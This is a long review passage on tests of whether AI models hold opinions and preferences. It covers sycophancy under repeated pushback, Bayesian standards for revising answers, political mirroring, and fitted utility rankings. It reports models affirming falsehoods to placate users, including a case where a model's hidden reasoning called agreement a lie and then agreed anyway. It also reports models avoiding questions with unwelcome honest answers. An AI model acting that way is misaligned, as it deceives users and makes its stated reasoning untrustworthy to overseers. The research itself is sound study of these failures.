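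Each conversation ended at its first collapse, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would have recovered. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which seven models were repeatedly given the same false statement. Some models do recover, since some in that study went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the statement. Depending on the model, they affirmed it in only 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. These figures conflict less with the table than they seem to, because the collapse rate counts conversations rather than responses. A model that affirmed a falsehood once in every 25-turn conversation would have a collapse rate of 100% but would have affirmed it in only 4% of its replies.

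Tang and colleagues could also read some models' written reasoning, and the right position still appeared there in 50% to 89% of the collapsed replies they analysed. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept its position until turn 12. In its reasoning, it then called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. That looks much more like placating the user than being persuaded. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with models weakening their position, which happened in 44.3% of the turns that used them.

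### Whether newer assistants are firmer

Informal tests have found current products less likely to change their answers. For TWiT, Mikah Sargent asked GPT-6 for the capital of Australia and whether 51 is a prime number. He objected to each answer three times, finally demanding in frustration that it admit he was right, but GPT-6 kept the correct answer every time.

In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) applied the UNESCO report's three kinds of pressure in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about climate change. None of the assistants gave way at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by saying that the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, and in four of those five it did so after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist.

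This test was small, and by Wilson's formula, no failures in 27 conversations is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with UNESCO's. If these products gave up a quarter of their correct answers at the first objection, the chance of seeing no failures in 27 conversations would be less than one in a thousand. Illingworth notes that the UNESCO report names only two of the 15 models in its experiment and gives no results by model, so weaker models may account for much of the fall. The choice of claims may also explain some of the difference.

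Developers have been training against this behaviour. Sokol and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that it used post-training to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5. They also cite Anthropic's documentation, which describes testing its Claude 4.5 models for sycophancy over several turns and later creating training data for Opus 4.7 that dealt specifically with pushback. Researchers from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M presented a study at EMNLP, a conference on language AI, in which enough pushback could get a chatbot to repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat. According to TWiT, the University of Cincinnati says companies have made substantial changes since then.

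This training probably helped, but Sokol and colleagues point out that their experiment can't show what made the newer models firmer. They suggest checking whether the firmness extends to kinds of pressure and to facts that the training didn't cover. It's also worth checking whether the models still accept valid corrections, because an assistant that never yields to "You are wrong" will also keep its mistakes. Whether trained firmness could count as belief is a separate question.

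Differences in the length of the pressure and the difficulty of the facts help explain the mixed results. Sargent objected three times to answers about facts that most reference books would settle. Tang and colleagues allowed up to 24 follow-ups, fitted each one to the model's last reply, and often asked about obscure facts. They found that fitting the follow-ups to the replies produced many more collapses than using a script written in advance. An assistant that passes a short test may therefore still give way to a persistent user.

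### From facts to opinions

Most of these tests use factual questions because researchers can then tell which changed answers are mistakes. There is much less evidence about opinions, and it is mixed.

He and colleagues included questions from opinion surveys and treated each model's first answer as the correct one. They saw similar declines on these questions, so the older models tended to move away from their first answers under pressure. But a model with no real leaning would also do that.

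The stereotypes Tang and colleagues used are closer to a question of values, and all four commercial models held their positions better on them than on facts. This doesn't show that models hold opinions more firmly than facts, because developers train assistants specifically not to endorse stereotypes and have much less reason to train them to hold a firm view on data-centre moratoriums.

Sargent also tested a personal judgment, using an invented quarrel in which Alex cancels on Jordan's birthday dinner an hour beforehand to finish some work. GPT-6 blamed Alex whether the user claimed to be Alex or Jordan, which is a sign of stability. When "Alex" objected, and then added that other people didn't blame him either, GPT-6 still blamed him, but "only slightly". Neither message contained anything new about the dinner. A test that counted only reversals would record this as perfect stability,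 so tests of opinion need to measure how strong a verdict is as well as which side it takes.

Assistants may give way even more easily on matters of taste. Illingworth says that an AI tool will sometimes praise one of his poems and then agree that it's trash as soon as he calls it that. This is an anecdote, but data from real conversations with Claude also suggest that the subject matters a great deal. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall and in 38% of those about spirituality, where few answers can be checked. Sycophancy can include agreeing with the user from the start, though, so these figures don't measure how often Claude abandoned a stated view.

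When a question has no right answer, researchers can't separate corrections from mistakes, but they can object to whichever answer the assistant gives and compare how often it abandons each. Suppose an assistant picks A in some fresh conversations and B in others, and the user objects every time. If it abandons A in 20% of cases and B in 60%, it leans towards A even under pressure. If the objections continued and those rates held, the share of A answers would settle at 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6), or 75%, according to the formula that He and colleagues used for accuracy. An assistant that abandoned both equally often would settle at 50%, however strongly it favoured A at the start.

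## Objecting with arguments, and judging whether a change was warranted

Anyone who holds an opinion should sometimes change it in response to an argument, so a reversal after an argument like the one Sanders gave Claude doesn't by itself show whether Claude holds opinions. It matters whether the argument justified a change that large.

### How far an argument should move an answer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to judge this. Written with odds, it is

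new odds = old odds × P(objection | answer right) / P(objection | answer wrong).

Suppose an assistant is 80% confident in an answer, or odds of 4 to 1. A user then raises an objection that is three times as likely to come up when the answer is wrong as when it is right. The odds fall to 4 to 3, or 57%, so the assistant should keep its answer but state it less firmly. If it had started at 60%, or 3 to 2, the odds would fall to 1 to 2, or 33%. When there are only two possible answers, the assistant should then switch, as it should for any starting confidence below 75%.

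A revision can be warranted even if the new answer is wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change by the support available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes right.

Bayes' rule also predicts that a model that is already confident in an answer will move more in response to an objection than to an equally strong argument in favour. In this example, the supporting argument would raise the model's confidence by 12 points, from 80% to 92%, while the objection lowers it by 23. So a model that reacts more to disagreement than to agreement may be doing nothing wrong, though this is easy to mistake for weakness.

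The standard is much harder to apply to moral and political questions. A researcher can count how often a given kind of objection accompanies a wrong answer to a maths problem, but not to a question like whether to ban cars from a city centre, because there is no agreed list of right answers. Anyone who wants the ban can also find a decent argument for it whether or not it's a good idea, so hearing one is weak evidence, and the assistant has probably already seen the argument in training. But people sometimes change their minds without learning any new fact, because an argument shows them that two of their principles conflict, and the formula above doesn't obviously account for such changes.

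One check does work without a list of right answers. A coherent believer's confidence now must equal the average of the confidences it expects to have later:

c = q × c_A + (1 − q) × c_B,

where c is its confidence in position A, q is the chance that the next user argues for A, and c_A and c_B are its confidence in A after hearing each side. Suppose an assistant is 70% confident in A and expects to hear each side equally often. If it ends at 90% after the case for A and at 10% after the case against, the average is 50%, not 70%. Either the starting figure was wrong or the arguments moved it too far, even if each change looked reasonable alone. Researchers therefore learn more by arguing both sides, in separate conversations, than by arguing only against the assistant.

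### Political opinions under argument

For *Echoes of Agreement*, Avneet Kaur gave four models arguments, written by GPT-4, for and against each of the 62 Political Compass statements. Kaur scored the answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement and averaged ten runs. When the argument came after the model's own first answer, Mistral's average went from −0.30 to −0.54 with opposing arguments and to +0.46 with supporting ones. All four models moved further when the arguments went against their average lean, as Bayes' rule would predict, though an average over 62 statements is a crude measure of lean. The strength of an argument also affected how often the models moved toward its position.

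The prompts may have exaggerated the effect. They asked for the "correct opinion" and told the model to answer no matter how controversial the topic was, so a model could have taken the argument as a hint about which answer was correct.

Kabir and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 12 models, most of them small, using 19 statements about economic policy. They called an opinion "true" if the model kept it after reading the arguments and "pretended" if it didn't. This assumes that a strong argument never changes the mind of someone who really holds an opinion, which is the point in dispute.

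Kabir and colleagues also reported that models behaved consistently on up to 95% of the statements. They tested each model with no instructions, playing a left-winger, and playing a right-winger. They counted a statement as consistent if the model held firm in at least one of those settings and never held firm on opposite sides. A model could therefore give way in two of the three settings and still count as consistent, so the 95% isn't the share of answers that the models kept. With no instructions, the models kept about 51% of their answers, going by the shares that the researchers give for each group of models.

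The test closest to a real argument with a user is *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. Nogueira and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 play users who discussed 38 topics with 13 assistants, in five-turn conversations in Portuguese. On each topic, one user supported a claim, such as that Brazil should decriminalise abortion, one opposed it and one was undecided. Another model judged where the assistant stood at the end. An assistant counted as mirroring on a topic if it sided with both the supporter and the opponent. The median assistant mirrored on 50% of topics when users asked for its opinion and on 79% when they argued instead. When users argued, the rates ranged from 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 95% for Llama 4 Maverick.

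Any assistant that started with a clear lean and mirrored users this much would fail the averaging check. However, users in the arguing condition never asked what the assistant thought, and the judge looked at whether it conceded their points. Some assistants may therefore have been acting as agreeable debating partners without revising any opinion.

In a follow-up, Nogueira and colleagues took 200 cases in which an assistant had picked a side with the undecided user, and had a new user argue the opposite. The assistant ended on the new user's side in 71% of cases when Opus 4.6 was arguing, and in 59% when two weaker models were. The quality of the argument therefore seems to matter somewhat, though the weaker models still succeeded in most cases. Where the assistant had begun neutral, the gap between the strongest and weakest arguers was only 6 points, and the researchers conclude that a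 strong arguer matters mainly when there is an opinion to change. That conclusion is doubtful because, by a rough calculation, samples of this size could easily produce gaps of 12 and 6 points by chance if the true gaps were equal.

The researchers also found that two identical runs of a conversation led to the same verdict only 79% of the time, so some of these "held" positions might have changed without any argument. But Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking gave way in only 6% to 27% of cases, depending on the arguer, so today's methods can evidently produce an assistant that keeps its position in a debate.

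A model may also change sides as a tactic. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, on which four models kept their answers when the questions were repeated and reworded. They then told each model about a judge who was likely to disagree with it, and asked which side it would like to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side, but they were more persuasive when they defended their earlier answers, which suggests that those answers still had some influence. Another explanation is that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which judged the debates but did not play the judge described to the models, shared their views.

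### Why some opinions hold and others give way

In the Brazilian study, nearly all the large models mirrored the user's views on euthanasia, online betting and veganism, even when asked directly for an opinion. Seven of the nine supported same-sex marriage largely regardless of who asked. Most also held firm on homeopathy and the shape of the Earth under direct questioning. But when users argued, some models conceded points against vaccines, climate science and evolution. Conceding points against evolution is clearly a failure because the case against it is so weak, but it is harder to say the same of a model that changes its answer on euthanasia.

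The models Kaur tested consistently rejected claims of racial superiority and agreed that governments should punish businesses that mislead the public. Their answers shifted easily on whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation, and on whether charity helps the disadvantaged better than social security does.

Unequal starting confidence could explain much of this, since an argument that overturns a 60% lean may not overturn an 80% lean. Kabir and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They asked each question repeatedly and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. When they compared opinions that later changed with opinions that didn't, the one that changed had the more varied answers in 78% of pairs in the best case.

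A skilled advocate also has far more good arguments available on prison policy than on racial superiority. Post-training may also make some answers hard to change, which is how Kaur explains the rigidity on topics such as pornography. All three explanations predict firm answers on racism and more changeable ones on punishment, and none of these experiments distinguishes between them.

The topic doesn't fully determine whether an opinion survives argument, either. Kabir and colleagues give a model's rejection of the claim that charity is better than social security as an example of an opinion that did. Kaur lists the same claim among those on which models changed their opinions most easily.

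### Whether models yield in the right places

Factual questions allow a sharper test. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes the modest standard that a model shouldn't defer more often on answers it is more confident in, however stubborn or deferential it is overall.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, applied this standard to seven models. They measured each model's confidence in an answer, told it the answer was incorrect, and recorded whether it kept the answer. They then sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share kept. The correlation is 1 if the share rises with every band and −1 if it falls with every band.

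GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44, so both tended to change answers they were less sure of. But the score depends only on the order of the confidence bands, so a model that kept 90% of the answers it was least sure of and 91% of those it was most sure of could still score 1. Despite its high score, GPT-4o kept 60% of its wrong answers, along with 77% of its right ones.

The result can also depend on how researchers measure confidence. On one set of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when they asked it whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. It scored +0.64 when they sampled 100 answers and counted how many agreed. Anyone who says that a model "gave up a belief it was sure of" therefore has to choose between such measures.

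In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models ten-option questions on medicine, economics and business. They repeated each question 50 or 100 times and treated a model as certain of an answer if it gave that answer every time. They then had the model choose from four of the options, suggested a fifth, which was always wrong, and asked it to decide between that and its first choice.

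On economics, the models switched on average 10% of the time when certain and 38% when uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B's rates were 7% and 77%. Models also switched more when the suggestion was plausible, and generally when it came from a supposed expert. This is roughly what Bayes' rule requires, since lower initial certainty and better evidence should both lead to more changes.

However, uncertainty accounts for less of the switching than the paper's title suggests. On medical diagnosis questions, excluding those on which a model was uncertain lowers the average switching rate only from 31% to 29%. In the remaining cases, the model had not chosen the suggested option in any sample and the user gave no argument for it, so switching 29% of the time is hard to defend.

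Pal and colleagues used medical records to test directly whether a model follows Bayes' rule. They showed the model some of a patient's measurements and recorded the probability it gave that the patient had diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and recorded the probability again. Separately, they asked how likely those new measurements were with and without diabetes. Under Bayes' rule, these likelihoods and the first probability determine what the second probability should have been.

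The models missed that target by a wide margin, with an average squared gap that ranged from 0.06 for Llama to about 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, or typical gaps of 24 and 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, although it drew on more information. Taking each probability from a single-letter answer may explain some of the mismatch, but it doesn't easily explain why the predictions got worse with more information.

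Claims about health also allow researchers to vary the strength of the evidence. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, challenged four models' views on 12 such claims. The source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user (a = 1) to the World Health Organization (a = 4), and the evidence from a small pilot study (e = 1) to a large randomised trial (e = 4). The models rated their agreement on a seven-point scale, and the researchers calculated

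trust elasticity = (shift towards the counter-claim) / (a × e).

A one-point shift scores 1 when the evidence is the Reddit user's pilot study and 1/16 when it is the WHO's trial, so a high average mostly shows that weak evidence can move the model. The averages were low on clearly false claims, from 0.02 to 0.26. All four models moved more on claims that overstated a real effect and on sensible claims stated in absolute terms. Some of that movement was probably warranted, because a model should soften an absolute claim in response to a good challenge.

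Qi and Lerman also looked in two of the models for internal signs of uncertainty that correlated with being persuaded. In Qwen, the sign was the gap between the model's stated confidence and the confidence implied by its token probabilities. In Llama, it was how much the spread of those probabilities changed. The correlations were only 0.18 and 0.19, so each measure accounts for less than 4% of the variation, too little to predict which answers would change.

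Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, applied various persuasion strategies to six models and found that the models gave way faster when they had to state how confident they were. But Pal and colleagues found that a similar instruction made most models' changes fit their confidence better. Both results can be true, because a model may change its mind more often overall while still giving up its least certain answers first.

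### Refusing to revise

An assistant can score well on a test that counts only how often it gives in, even if it keeps its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues tested four recent models with suggestions from users and from sources described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. In half the cases, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the suggestions from users and 98% of those from trustworthy sources, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus looks much less sycophantic if only the users' suggestions are counted, but it also distinguished less between users and trustworthy sources.

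The same experiments give reason to doubt that models yield mainly to please the user. All the models followed false claims from credible sources more often than false claims from the user, and it made little difference whether they expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer. That differs from the case in which DeepSeek V4 Pro called agreement a lie in its reasoning and then agreed anyway. Models probably yield sometimes to placate the user, and sometimes because they learn from the conversation in the ordinary way but give the user's word too much weight.

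If so, training against sycophancy could also damage useful learning. Ma, Zou and colleagues tested this on four small open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026). They measured how often a model dropped a right answer when a user merely disagreed, and how often it corrected a wrong one after reading relevant evidence. In one example, a model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, then corrects itself after reading a note about Max Bruch's concerto. The researchers then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure.

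On a fact-checking task, this training cut Llama 3.1 8B's unwarranted changes by 33 percentage points, but it also cut its warranted corrections by about 50 points. On questions about obscure people and works, however, the same kind of training reduced unwarranted changes and increased warranted corrections. Training for both goals at once helped, but a trade-off remained in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

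Even before this training, all four models were less likely to correct themselves when the evidence began with "I think", as though it were the user's own claim, than when the researchers presented the same text as a reference note. The average drop was between 7 and 15 points. These models may therefore be less likely to accept a good argument from a user than the same argument from a document.

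Shapira and colleagues found a possible reason for the trade-off inside two small open models. They identified the weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers and set 1,000 of them to zero, out of billions. Sycophancy fell and general abilities barely changed, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of learning from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. Repeating the original search with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours depend on partly the same weights.

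The same model can be both too stubborn and too easily swayed. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Choosing an answer made these models more confident in it and more reluctant to change it. But they also gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, in a way that Bayes' rule can't account for. Whether such a model seems stubborn or easily swayed may depend on whether the user contradicts its answer.

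A model's resistance to correction is also hard to predict from the question. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes models that resisted outside feedback even when given several chances to correct their answers. Different models mostly resisted feedback on different questions, and the difficulty of the reasoning didn't explain the resistance.

The trade-off between resisting pressure and accepting correction may partly result from how researchers run these tests. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when small models have to reply briefly, a single tendency governs both giving in to pressure and correcting mistakes, so suppressing one suppresses the other. When the models had enough space to finish their reasoning, the two behaviours were no longer linked in this way, and self-correction became the larger effect in most of the settings tested. The tests used models with at most 8 billion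 parameters and a challenge that contained no information, so they don't show whether longer replies would also help a large assistant tell a good argument from a bad one.

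## Testing stated preferences

Preferences have to fit together in a way that opinions need not. A person can want cars out of the city centre without having any view on schools, but someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa should also prefer tea to cocoa, and should accept a small inconvenience, such as a longer queue, to get it. A test of an assistant's preferences therefore has to check whether the assistant can rank options, whether the ranking holds when the options are paired differently, and whether it still guides the assistant's choices when the favourite comes with a drawback.

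Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if an agent that prefers x to y and y to z always prefers x to z. When transitivity fails, preferences can form a cycle. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, when it had to choose which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete, so no ranking of the three people fits all three choices.

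Cycles also make an agent easy to exploit, because it would pay a little for each swap around the cycle and end up with what it had at the start. If an agent's preferences over a finite list are complete and transitive, they can't cycle, and a utility function U can describe them:

U(x) > U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y.

Random choices will often look consistent. Three options give three pairs and eight possible patterns of choice. Only two of those patterns are cycles, so an agent that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

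### Fitting a ranking to an assistant's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models forced choices between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually sampled each prompt ten times.

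They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the assistant picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the assistant picks the first 84% of the time. A good fit means that a single ranking, plus some noise, accounts for most of the choices.

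The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. The chance of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Some comparisons on the list were easy, since almost any model will rank a kayak above an asteroid strike. But the smaller models did worse on the same list, so easy comparisons can't explain the improvement with scale. It is harder to tell whether the preferences are the model's own, because a model that had only learned what people tend to want could produce an equally tidy ranking.

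Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether changes of wording altered the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, changed the option labels and put long software logs before the question. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. A strong correlation can hide a shift shared by all the answers, which matters in the Political Compass studies but not here, because adding the same amount to every utility leaves every choice unchanged. However, a strong correlation across such different outcomes can hide reversals between outcomes that are nearly tied.

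### What it means to pick "A" both times

As with opinion questions, the order of the options sometimes decided the answer. GPT-4o picked "A" when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and picked "A" again when the researchers swapped them. Mazeika and colleagues averaged the results from the two orders, so always picking "A" counted as a 50–50 split. They interpret that split as indifference, reasoning that a model with no preference always picks "A" when it has to choose.

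When the sum was raised to $10,000, GPT-4o took the money in both orders, and when the sum was lowered to $1,000, the model took the car in both. So the order effect appeared only where the two options were close in value. Across many models, averaging the answers from both orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

A slight, meaningless bias towards "A" is a simpler explanation that fits both findings just as well. Such a bias would also matter most in close calls, as it does with opinions, and averaging would improve the fit by removing it. Averaging is reasonable either way, but it doesn't show that the model is using "A" to express anything.

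Averaging can also understate strong preferences. If an order effect moves a 95% preference to 99% in one order and 83% in the other, the average is 91%.

A 50–50 average also doesn't distinguish indifference from having no settled way to compare the options. An agent that is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000 should prefer $3,100 to the car. If an agent still picks whichever option is labeled "A" at $3,100, $3,500 and $4,000, it more likely can't compare the two, which means its preferences are incomplete.

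### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The most striking result in *Utility Engineering* concerned human lives. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives. By comparing the curves, they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

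Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair of countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely constructs the answers, and that researchers shouldn't interpret them as stable values inside the model. (Psychologists have made a similar argument about some human preferences.)

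*Utility Engineering* partly addresses this by noting that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country if asked outright. A neutral answer has no downside for the model, and post-training probably rewards it on a question like this. The four-point scale also produced a pattern similar to the original, so the forced answers weren't simply random. But the rerun does undermine the inference from those answers to a "deeply ingrained" bias, because nobody had tested whether GPT-4o would favour one country in a task where it was free to treat them equally.

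The ten-to-one figure can also make a modest lean look enormous. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between their lives is

e^((b₁ − b₂) / a).

The less a model responds to the number of lives, the more extreme the exchange rate becomes. If a is 0.3 and the gap between b₁ and b₂ is 0.69, the exchange rate is about 10. But with variances of 0.5, the model would pick the favoured country only about 75% of the time when the numbers of lives were equal.

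Khan and colleagues found other effects of format. They had five models compare job application letters that had the same content but expressed different cultural values, such as individualism or collectivism. Some of the largest shifts came when they told the models to give reasons before rating the letters. They acknowledge that their experiments are narrow too, and that preferences may be stable in particular settings.

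### Later replications

The basic finding has held up on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model on every subject. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which tested choices between portfolios, scored transitivity from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. But those models didn't treat identical portfolios symmetrically, and adding another option changed the odds of their choosing one existing option over another.

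Chawla and colleagues challenge the idea that a single ranking lies behind the choices. They tested seven open-weight models on jokes, self-driving car dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with four wordings of each question and both orders. If one ranking produced the choices, with equally large noise on every option, then whenever x beats y and y beats z at least half the time,

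P(x ≻ z) ≥ max(P(x ≻ y), P(y ≻ z)).

The models broke this rule too often for sampling error to explain, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. Such a mixture can produce cycles although each ranking is consistent. Suppose a model follows each of these rankings a third of the time:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
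- C, A, B

It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

This conflicts less with *Utility Engineering* than it seems to. The rule is stricter than a ban on cycles, and Mazeika and colleagues' model can break it without creating a cycle, because the model allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. If C's utility varies a lot, for example, A can beat B 99% of the time but beat C only 75% of the time, even though C has the lowest average utility. Real cycles like the one with the athlete are a bigger problem, because a single Thurstonian ranking can explain them only as accidents of sampling. Chawla and colleagues also used fairly small models and compared similar items, such as one joke with another, where cycles are more likely.

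They suggest that a model may contain a "parliament" of perspectives acquired from many authors. But me-or-you differences of value are an incomplete explanation, because in their tests a small model called OLMo 3 needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for city populations, which aren't a matter of perspective. Some of the rankings may reflect different rules of thumb.

### Making models do what they choose

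A model that says it prefers a kayak never receives one, so its choice has no consequence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tried to give choices a consequence by making 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. The models chose between two questions to answer in one experiment, between pieces of professional work in another, and between a shorter and a longer version of the same task in a third.

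The researchers found fewer cycles and stronger preferences in more capable models, as Mazeika and colleagues had. Several models had a large bias towards options in one position, which the researchers estimated and removed instead of interpreting it as indifference. The models preferred explaining concepts to making ethical judgments or recommending products. The gap between the most and least popular types of question was usually large enough for the most popular to be chosen over the least popular 97% of the time.

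The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that, other things being equal, they would turn down such a question about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, but it may instead come from training that discourages risky replies. In that case, the choice reflects an output policy at least as much as a preference.

The experiment with shorter and longer tasks comes closest to attaching a burden to a choice, because the longer version meant more work. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. A dislike of tedium would produce this pattern, but the experiment is partly meant to help settle whether extra work is a burden to a model at all.

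Preferences for outcomes may have less influence on behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe similar work by Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance and found no reliable effect. A model might fail to work harder for a preferred outcome because it doesn't care about the outcome, because it doubts that the promised outcome will happen, or because it is already doing its best.

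### Four rooms and some coins

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested whether three Claude models would give something up to get what they said they liked. They first asked each model 300 times, in three different wordings, what it wanted to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding, especially when asked what they would "most like" to discuss.

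The researchers then put each model in a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics. The other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. In some sessions, all the rooms were free to enter. In others, the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the criticism room cost 2. In a third set, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and the criticism room earned 20. Each model had ten sessions of each kind.

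When the rooms were free, 42% of the letters Opus 4 read came from its favourite room, as did 55% of those Sonnet 4 read. Opus 4's share fell to 36% with entry fees and 33% with rewards for entry, and Sonnet 4's fell to 28% and 25%. Opus 4 still read more letters in its favourite room than in any other, but Sonnet 4 switched to the room of criticism when that paid best. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference for its stated topics even when the rooms were free, and it spent most of its time collecting coins when criticism paid best.

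Tagliabue and Dung argue that continuing to choose a room that costs ten times as much suggests a strong preference. But the higher price was a weaker deterrent than that comparison implies, because the models started with 200 coins and could read all 20 letters in the favourite room for one entry fee of 20. The coins bought nothing except entry, and the models often misunderstood the rules. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty. It is reasonable to conclude that Opus 4's choice of topics matched what it had said and survived a mild disincentive, but not that the experiment measured how much it valued the topics.

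The rewards are hard to interpret for a similar reason. A model trained to score well on tasks may assume that the goal is to collect coins. Sonnet 3.7 may therefore have pursued them because it thought the researchers wanted it to, in which case its behaviour doesn't show that it preferred coins to conversation.

### Sharing money and waiting for a better job

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found one preference that was stable in some respects and fragile in others. They asked ten open-weight models to divide a sum of money with another player who couldn't stop them from keeping it all. Most offered close to half, at least in some versions of the game, and the size of the sum made almost no difference.

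To measure the preference, the researchers used a formula in which p is the share offered:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is what the model keeps. The second penalises keeping more than half, and the third penalises giving away more than half. When the model offers less than half, each extra unit of money it offers reduces what it keeps by 1 and the penalty by 2α, so a model with α above 0.5 should offer half. The estimated α for Mistral Small 3.2 was about 2.3.

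Yet the same model's offer depended heavily on how the researchers described its role. It recommended giving away about 6% when it advised the player with the money. It offered about 29% when the prompt addressed it directly as that player, and about 51% when the prompt described two players and told it to act as the one with the money. An adviser might reasonably look after a client's interests and still be generous personally, so the 6% is easy to defend. But the model was playing the same role in the other two cases, so the gap between 29% and 51% is harder to defend.

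Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade with an institutional buyer, and offers from the two Llama 4 models fell to zero. This needn't be inconsistent either, since few people who share a windfall with a stranger would also give a bank a discount. But "prefers fairness" is too broad a description of what the models did.

Patience was less stable. The researchers had eight of the models accept or reject job offers while collecting unemployment benefit, and used the lowest wage each model would accept to work out how much it valued future pay. The larger models usually had a clear cut-off. But the implied value of the next day's pay averaged from 20% to 80% of the same pay today, depending on the model and the story. Even with the same model and story, it typically varied by 20 to 30 percentage points as the wages and benefits changed. Part of this may be bad arithmetic,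 because the right cut-off is hard to calculate, and a perfectly patient agent that got it wrong would look impatient.

### What models report about themselves

Models' reports about their own condition have been less stable than their choices. In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave the three Claude models and an open-weight model a 42-statement questionnaire on wellbeing, which covered topics such as autonomy and purpose. They presented each statement in a new conversation, and total scores could range from 42 to 294.

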